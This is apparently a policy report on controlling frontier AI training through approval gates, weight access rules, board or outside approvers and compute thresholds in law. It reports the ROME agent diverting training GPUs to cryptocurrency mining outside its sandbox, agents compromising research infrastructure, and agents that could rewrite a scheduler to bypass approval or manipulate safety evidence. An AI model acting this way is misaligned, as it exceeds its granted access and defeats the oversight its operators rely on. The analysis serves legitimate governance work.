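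| OpenAI guidelines, September 2026 | Safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning | Outside their scope | Outside their scope | Senior leaders, each with a veto | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No general approval | Safety case for some large-scale uses | Safety case at dangerous capability levels | Company governance bodies | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | No general approval, but a duty to stop at critical risk | Access for a few experts at high risk | Leadership approval | Senior leaders | No |

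### Approval for model weights

Companies have described approval for access to model weights (a model's parameters) in more detail than approval for compute. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to end permanent, high-level access to its weights. Employees would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm their identity with a hardware device. They would then get temporary access with as few permissions as possible, and some steps would need authorisation from more than one person.

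These rules are mainly meant to stop people stealing a model, and they don't limit how much compute an employee uses on it. In the same plans, Anthropic said it wanted to give researchers good tools that work "without direct access to model weights". A researcher with such tools could start a large training job on a model without asking to see its weights. A team could also train a new model, or download an open-weight one, whose parameters are public, without permission from the people who guard the company's own models.

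An approval gate for compute has the opposite weakness. The scheduler would not stop someone from copying a file of weights, because copying takes almost no compute. The two controls work best together, with the storage system releasing weights only to approved jobs and the scheduler limiting what those jobs can do.

### Apollo Research's proposal

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposed rules for the stage after training, when a company starts using a model internally. The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, worried that a company might use a model for AI research without realising that the model was secretly pursuing its own goals. They also worried that a company might use its models to gain enormous power without the public noticing.

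Their proposal would sort access into tiers. Employees could use the most advanced systems only if their work required it, and perhaps only with a security clearance. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. Before using a model internally, the company would test it for hidden goals and describe its abilities and safeguards in a document for cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

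Stix and colleagues drew on rules for other dangerous research, including work with biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. Those fields also assess risks and restrict access before a product reaches the public. The comparison supports the general idea, but it can't show whether the tiers would work in an AI company, where thousands of employees and agents may have a use for a new model on its first day. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally.

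The proposal controls who can use a finished system, so it wouldn't stop a dangerous training run, but parts of it could be used in an approval gate. An employee's tier could determine which starting models they may name in a request, and the board could provide the approver from outside the team. The same tiers could apply to AI agents, since Stix and colleagues count access by AI systems as internal use.

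OpenAI has since named Apollo as one of four outside organisations that will evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring on site (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). This is a different task from approving individual runs, but assessors who can see a company's records could check whether its approvers follow their own rules.

### The cost to research speed

An approval requirement delays short jobs proportionally more than long ones. A two-day review adds 2% to the length of a hundred-day training run but turns a one-hour experiment into a 49-hour one. A rule that discouraged early experiments, like those behind DeepSeek's attention design, could do a lot of harm to research, including safety research.

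Supporters of a gate can reply that most jobs would never reach a reviewer. Suppose a company starts 5,000 jobs a week, and each review takes two people two hours. Reviewing every job would take 500 full-time staff. If the software sends only 1% of jobs to reviewers, five people are enough. The scheduler can also give the chips to other teams during a review, so they needn't sit idle.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how much an approval gate could disrupt research. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under new controls, while others needed changes first. On August 18, a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI's largest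 planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company prioritized safety and alignment work in the move.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of the work was engineering, such as isolating jobs from the internet and from each other, so a review alone should cost less. But reviewers will often approve a job only if the team adds safeguards, which can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors. That figure doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's compute, so Constantin overstates it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". In the invented job, if 400 of the 500 chips ran the model and the other 100 updated it, monitoring would need the equivalent of about 80 more chips.

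The claim that few jobs need review is also weaker for the most advanced work. Astra-class models had a large share of the chips at OpenAI, which suggests that researchers want to work on the strongest models, and a risk-based rule targets those same models. Even if only 1% of jobs went to reviewers, they could include much of the research the company cares about most.

Approving whole projects would reduce the delay. The team in the example could get one budget, one starting model and a fixed set of tools for three months. Its researchers and agents could then run hundreds of experiments without asking again. They would need new approval for a stronger model, internet access or more compute.

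## What can an approval gate stop, and where does it fail?

An approval gate works best against people and AI agents who have no authority to approve jobs themselves. It could stop an employee from secretly starting a large training run, but it would do little to stop a chief executive from starting one.

### Employees and agents acting alone

Ordinary permissions and quotas let users choose their own work. Suppose a team has a quota of 500 H100s. Any member can start a job on all of them and, if no colleague objects, keep it running for months. A gate with the illustrative limit of 10²³ FLOP would have the scheduler stop that job after about six days at 40% utilisation, unless two approvers had signed for more compute. A job that used one of the company's strongest models couldn't start without their signatures.

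An approval gate can also block jobs submitted by an AI agent. An agent often works with its user's permissions, so its jobs look like the user's own, but the gate requires signatures that the agent doesn't have.

The gate also records the stated purpose of each job. Without that record, an investigator can see which account used the chips but can't compare the result with what the requester said the job was for. People are probably less likely to make a bad request if they know that two colleagues and an auditor will see it.

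In two well-known incidents, however, the misuse took place inside work that the company had already authorised, where a gate offers less protection.

### ByteDance and the intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company claims that the intern tampered with a project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. ByteDance says the interference affected one research project in its commercial technology team and no official projects.

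Posts on Chinese social media described a much larger attack, involving 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, reported that ByteDance called those figures "seriously exaggerated". By late November ByteDance had sued the intern in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, plus expenses and a public apology. The damages sought are far below the rumoured losses, which fits ByteDance's denial, though a damages claim doesn't measure actual losses. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*.

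If ByteDance is right, the intern damaged a legitimate project instead of starting a forbidden one. Approvers would have had no reason to refuse that project, and a gate that checks only the model, data, tools and budget wouldn't detect altered code. Engineers could add a hash of the training code to the signed permission, so that the scheduler blocks any job whose code has changed since approval. But researchers change their code many times a day, so a company would probably do this only for its largest runs, which might not include a research project like ByteDance's. Requiring a second person to review every change to shared code would be a more direct protection.

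The log could have been more useful. The company and the intern disagree about what happened, and a record that neither could edit would have helped whichever side was telling the truth.

The alleged motive also points to a risk of approval gates. Refusing more requests gives more people a grievance about compute, and some of them will still have access to the cluster. Giving written reasons and a way to appeal might help.

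### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

In the second incident, the unauthorised user was the model being trained. A research team linked to Alibaba was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent that writes and runs software. According to the team's report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alarms about traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations.

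The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alarms returned over several runs, at times when ROME was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed it starting the actions that led to the traffic. ROME had diverted GPUs from its training to cryptocurrency mining, which raised the team's costs. Its tasks included no instruction to mine, and it didn't need to mine to complete them.

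The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent was responsible, but it is less clear why it started mining. The team called the behaviour a side effect of letting an agent use tools freely during reinforcement learning, which describes the circumstances but doesn't explain why the agent chose to mine. The team gave no figure for the compute it lost.

Approving the training run wouldn't have prevented the mining, because ROME used chips that the run had already received. The scheduler classified the activity as part of an approved job on its own machines. A budget would have limited the total loss, but a small diversion is hard to spot from utilisation alone because utilisation varies so much between jobs.

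The request form's question about internet access might have helped more, because approvers could have insisted on isolating the agent. But the team thought it had already isolated the agent. It wrote that the behaviour took place "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" (a closed environment for running code safely). An honest request would therefore have described an isolated agent, and approvers who believed it would have signed. Someone would have had to test the sandbox before the run and monitor its traffic during the run to catch the mistake.

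Sorting requests by the strength of the model might not have caught ROME either, because a small model with tools can still misuse a cluster. ROME's developers compared it with larger rivals of over 100 billion parameters, so it was much smaller than Beam.

### When the leaders want the project

A gate can't bind the people who control it. Executives appoint the approvers, can replace them, and set the limits that determine which jobs need approval. An approver who refuses a run that the chief executive wants can delay it, argue against it and put the objection on record. This may change the chief executive's mind. If it doesn't, the company can overrule the approver or change the rule. OpenAI's new guidelines give the head of safety a veto over training runs, but the company can rewrite them.

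On February 24, 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped what it had called a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its new policy separated the measures it would take whatever its competitors did from a more ambitious set that it recommended for the whole industry but wouldn't promise to follow alone.

Competition was the main reason. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

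Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to tell when a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

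According to GovAI's account of Anthropic's reasoning, the old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

These are serious arguments, but accepting the one about competition would weaken a promise to pause a great deal. Such a promise matters most when there is a lot to lose by pausing, and a large part of that loss is falling behind competitors. A promise that can be dropped because of competition will therefore tend to fail when it is most needed.

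Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis, thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" under its new policy.

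Some critics felt misled about how firm the original promise had been. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The 2024 version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones.

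Williams and Freund worried less about the lost promise than some others did, because they had already thought a pause unlikely and the clause had always made the promise conditional. On balance, they preferred an honest, weaker policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow. That is a reasonable view of Anthropic's choice, but it is discouraging for internal controls in general, because one of the best-known promises in the industry could last only as long as the company's leadership supported it.

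A company's leaders can still choose to stop training. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A short pause may therefore cost a company less than its leaders fear, though one day's trading is poor evidence about a long pause. But Anthropic's leaders chose this delay, so they can also choose when to end it.

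### Who could overrule them?

A board committee could approve the riskiest runs. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which makes them harder to overrule than an employee. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic's board should have to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability level, and a company could apply the same rule before training. Anthropic's board already has to approve changes to the safety policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

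But directors get most of their information from the executives they supervise, and they may find the argument about competition as persuasive as the executives do. The power to dismiss a chief executive can also be weak in practice. OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023 and then took him back. A committee would be more useful if it had its own technical staff and could read the gate's log directly.

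An outside approver would be more independent than an internal one. It could hold one of the signing keys, so the scheduler wouldn't start the largest runs without its agreement. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers suggest who might qualify. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. But these reviewers comment on reports and can't refuse a run.

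The same gap could arise with evaluators who work inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists "Embedded Evaluators With Employee-Like Access" among the principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such evaluators could learn far more than outsiders do now, but they would need separate authority to stop a run.

A company that voluntarily gives an outsider a key can also take it back, because the company's staff control the scheduler. But the outsider would know, and if the contract allowed the outsider to publish that fact, leaders would have to explain themselves. An internal approver usually can't make them do that.

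Only a legal duty would prevent leaders from changing the rule themselves. It would also weaken the argument about competition, because domestic competitors would face the same duty. Anthropic itself wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each frontier developer's safety arguments were adequate. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what this reasoning implied.

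Foreign competitors would remain a problem. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take a slowdown of many years, much longer than the US lead over China, so a national law probably wouldn't be enough without an international agreement. That argument is about slowing the whole field, though, and a law could still stop a particular reckless run at one company.

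Companies can set up a board committee before any law requires one. It would be a weak defence against a leadership united behind a dangerous project, but a good one against a single executive who is hiding something from the others.

### Approving a forecast

Even independent approvers have to decide before anybody knows what a run will produce. Anthropic ran into this problem with its first policy, which called for a model that passed its tests to stay below the dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 review, the company admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that safety margin, because its methods couldn't give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

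Testing a finished model is easier than forecasting, but the results can still be unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling out a crossing with confidence depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". People deciding whether to approve a new training run can't test the model yet, so they have only the plan and the results of earlier models.

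Approving a run in stages would help. If a hundred-day run needs new approval every ten days, an unexpected problem can develop for at most ten days before the next test. But the most informative tests may take much longer than that. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, and found that more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Reviewers on a ten-day schedule would have to rely on the kind of quick tests that left Anthropic uncertain. Tests between stages would also miss harm done during training, such as ROME's mining.

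A company therefore has to decide in advance what approvers should do when the evidence is unclear. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it introduced the relevant safeguards anyway. Approvers could likewise treat a job as risky when they can't tell whether it is. This would lead to more reviews and some unnecessary refusals, but without this rule the gate would be weakest for the newest models, which people understand least.

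### Relying on the cluster's software

Requiring two signatures gives little protection if the scheduler doesn't check them properly. The gate also depends on the storage system that releases models, the meters that count chip-hours and the log. A fault in any of these could let an unapproved job run or hide it afterwards.

AI agents increasingly write and operate software such as the compute scheduler. OpenAI has already had agents compromise its research infrastructure. If an agent can both request compute and change the scheduler, it can bypass the approval gate, which exists partly to restrain agents that misbehave.

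Agents could also affect the approvers' judgement. Anthropic's policy describes a risk of "high-stakes sabotage", in which AI systems used throughout an AI company manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Agents could also mislead approvers by mistake. For example, one agent might draft a request, another assess its risk and a third summarise it for both approvers. If all three run on the same model, they may miss the same problem, and both approvers will then rely on the same flawed assessment.

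The safest design would keep the gate small and separate from the rest of the cluster. It could run on its own machines, with code that only a few people, and no job-submitting agents, can change. Checking a signature or adding up chip-hours doesn't require an AI model, so engineers can use simple programs that people can inspect in full. The company would lose some speed because its agents couldn't repair or improve the gate on their own.

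A separate system should also check the gate's records. In ROME's case, the cloud provider's firewall raised the alarm before the training team noticed anything in its own data. A company could compare its scheduler's log with an independent count of the chips in use. If 10,000 chips were busy and the log accounted for only 9,000, the company would need to find out what the other 1,000 were running.

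## Does the size of a training run still show which models are dangerous?

An approval gate needs a rule for which jobs to hold, and a law needs one for which models to cover. Most laws on advanced AI base theirs on the amount of compute used in training. Training compute still identifies the companies building the strongest models fairly well, but it has become a weaker guide to which models are dangerous.

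### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. Officials can later check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. No one can test for dangerous abilities that early, because the model doesn't exist yet. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that compute thresholds also exempt small developers.

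Compute has also tracked ability for most of the past decade. Developers who trained similar models with more compute got better ones, and the improvement was regular enough to forecast. Sastry and colleagues relied on this pattern in 2024, though they already listed better algorithms and small specialised models among the weak points of compute-based rules.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | In effect | Maximum penalty |
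|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
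| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training. The EU's comes closest, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Officials may therefore learn of a run before it finishes. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) also list powers to demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce the model's risks or recall the model from the market.

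The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. Providers can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In California and New York, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so developers have no presumption to contest. New York's legislature passed a broader bill, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

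The EU amended its AI Act on July 8, 2026. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from the models covered by the 10²⁵ threshold, and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers. The threshold was still in force in September, when *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the main regimes.

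The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. It did include a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

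The 10²⁶ figure comes from a US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report runs of that size to the federal government. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the lower threshold still shows that a rule can be based on what a model learns as well as how much compute it uses.

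### Better methods shrink the run

A fixed threshold assumes that a given ability will keep requiring about the same amount of compute. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. If the compute needed for an ability halves every h months, then after t months a developer needs:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the halving time h is eight months, Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024. After two years, or three halvings, a later developer could match the model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After about 27 months, the compute needed would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the EU's presumption would no longer apply either.

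*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) implies a slower rate. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction by a factor of about 44 over six years, which means the compute needed halved every 13 months. At that rate, training an equivalent of the 10²⁶ model would take 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later and would fall below the EU threshold after about 44 months.

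That is a rough guide to the largest models. Patel and Han's biggest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. But Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in algorithms help more as runs get larger, so small experiments can miss much of their value. The experiment also excludes companies' secret methods and everything developers do after the first phase of training.

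After two years at either rate, the EU's law would still cover a model with the original's abilities, but California's and New York's laws would not.

People who want to "update" a threshold may disagree about the direction because they have different aims. If the aim is to cover only the leading developers, the number should rise as they build bigger clusters. If the aim is to catch models with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the number should fall. If the compute needed for that ability halves every 13 months, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to drop to 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years to keep catching it, and by then the limit would also cover many more harmless models.

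### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that bear on how quickly training is improving. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a score of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 50%. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

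In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's test data for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability the models gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and rises by about 17% a year at the new one.

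The change is striking because each further drop in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. But the record covers few models, and OpenAI may have been catching up. LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as bringing together two years of research. On this reading, the line is steep because OpenAI was clearing a backlog, and the steepness may not last.

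The measurement could also be misleading. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. Two broader indices of ability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

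Loss figures alone don't show how much of the fall in loss came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. A compute threshold would detect only the increase in run size.

The earlier, flat part of the curve may matter more for thresholds. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, almost entirely through work done after pretraining.

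### Ability added after pretraining

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about half the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) didn't depend on better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to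 the leading closed models.

Reinforcement learning uses training compute, so a threshold on total training compute can include it. But it makes the total a weaker guide to ability, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning may improve a model's abilities much more or much less than a FLOP of pretraining. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

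A count of training compute leaves out the compute used at inference. A model can use this compute to reason at greater length, or to produce many answers and pick the best. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass needs only 10²⁴ in a model that compensates with more compute at inference. The second model would be below every threshold in the table, and Ansari found that none of the regimes imposes a duty based on inference compute.

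Timing supports the idea that this matters. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, capabilities accelerated at about the time developers increased both reinforcement learning and inference compute. Three of its four measures showed the change. The fourth was based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which suggests that some of the gain depends on giving a model more attempts or tools. Because the two increases happened together, Epoch AI can't neatly separate their effects.

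Distillation lets a developer gain capabilities that someone else's compute produced. The EU's guidelines try to account for this by counting the original model's compute toward the distilled model's total. This works when one company owns both models, but a developer that secretly trains on the answers of a competitor's model is unlikely to report it and probably doesn't know how much compute the competitor used.

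### What counts towards the total

Developers with a model near a compute threshold have a reason to leave some of the compute out of their count. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs were used to help train V3.

Consider an invented project with these parts:

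| Activity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the final model | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic training data | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Experiments and abandoned versions | 4 × 10²⁴ |

Training the final model alone comes to 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. Including synthetic data, as the EU's guidelines do according to PPC Land, raises the total to 8 × 10²⁴. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute the developer used on the project, including failed versions, which would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and put the same model above the threshold.

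In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended a narrower method of counting training compute that leaves out discarded branches and repeated calculations. This makes some sense, because a failed experiment adds nothing directly to the final model's parameters. But a developer that trains ten versions and keeps the best one has used all ten to get its result. The narrow count may be better for estimating one model's ability, but it is easier to game than the broad count because developers could move work into versions they discard.

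Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. In Beam's case, a rule that counted only the chips updating the model would miss about four-fifths of the chip time, which was spent running the model.

Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, from the compute count, so that developers don't cut safety work to stay under a limit. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check. Casper and colleagues would also exempt open models and data that a developer gets for free, partly because their history is often impossible to trace. Regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months, so that it couldn't avoid the count by releasing its own models or data first.

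The exemption for open models leaves a large gap. A company could download a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, add 10²⁴ of its own and report only the smaller number. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want a separate rule for this, like the one in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 addresses the gap by counting the compute used for the original training as well as for later changes.

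Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

### Training across many sites

A developer could also try to hide a large run by splitting it among several sites. This is difficult with ordinary methods because the chips have to exchange results after every step. DiLoCo, a technique Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, greatly reduces this communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the result.

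Public training runs over the internet have grown quickly but remain small. In 2024, volunteers and companies on three continents trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. That took 6 × 10²² FLOP by the rule of thumb for training. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule. That is eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, but a twentieth of the EU threshold and about a two-hundredth of the American ones.

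A large company with private fibre between its buildings can do far more. Google trained the first version of Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. Such companies usually spread out training because no single site has enough power, and they have no need to hide.

Splitting a training run across sites would mainly defeat the search for big buildings. If the 29,000 H100s in the earlier example were spread over twenty sites, each site would draw less than 2 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre. But the developer would still need 29,000 chips, which would show up in sellers' and cloud providers' records if somebody added up the purchases and accounts. The developer's legal duties wouldn't change, because all three laws count the compute used for a model wherever it was used.

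### A first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made one of the strongest cases against compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that risk does not always rise with compute, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. A bigger model can be safer than a smaller one, and a threshold chosen for one generation of models can be wrong for the next.

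Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. The ones Ansari reviews want to keep thresholds but add capability tests and monitoring after release, and one group proposes a method for updating the EU's threshold. Ansari similarly calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that can't govern what happens after training.

The disagreement is therefore largely about what should happen when a model crosses the compute threshold. If crossing it triggers a notification and a set of tests, the developer of a harmless model spends some time and money, and the tests can clear the model. A ban or a long delay would harm that developer much more, and Hooker's objection would then be very hard to answer.

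A compute threshold used as a filter can still miss dangerous models, because nobody tests a model below the threshold unless another rule requires it. Better methods, distillation and inference compute all make dangerous models below the threshold more likely. The EU's power to designate smaller models matters for that reason, but officials can only use it if they learn that a model exists.

### Other triggers

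Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about more directly than training compute does. A test can show whether a model finds software flaws or helps with AI research, regardless of how much compute went into it. But a model can be tested only after at least some of its training, and the test may miss some of what it can do. METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

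The size of a training run is a less reliable sign of danger partly because models can use extra compute at inference. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes how some recent models keep improving when they get more compute for a task than they ever had in training. A tester with a small budget can therefore underestimate what the same model could do for a user with a larger budget.

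Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss instead. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't pass a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Loss would reflect improvements in algorithms and data that a FLOP count doesn't capture. Developers can also forecast loss to some extent before a run.

A shared limit based on loss per token would need careful definition. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token of Anthropic's models. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one company divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.50. Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear between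 0.70 and 0.68, so a difference as large as 0.19 would make a shared limit meaningless. Dividing total loss by the length of the text instead, as Ivanov did in effect, removes this problem.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for a limit on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning at all. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern, a limit on loss would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods. If Ivanov's estimate holds for closed models, even a strict cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

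A law could also use cost as a threshold alongside compute, and Casper and colleagues recommend setting the two separately so that either could trigger a duty. Paying human experts to write data is expensive but takes no compute. A developer could save money by generating data with a model, but that takes a lot of compute, so staying under one threshold would tend to push it towards the other.

A spending threshold can apply to a whole company as well as to one model. SB 53 moves toward a company-wide test by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a crude test, because a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it sells anything. A threshold based on total AI research spending would cover that start-up, as well as a company that splits its work among many small models.

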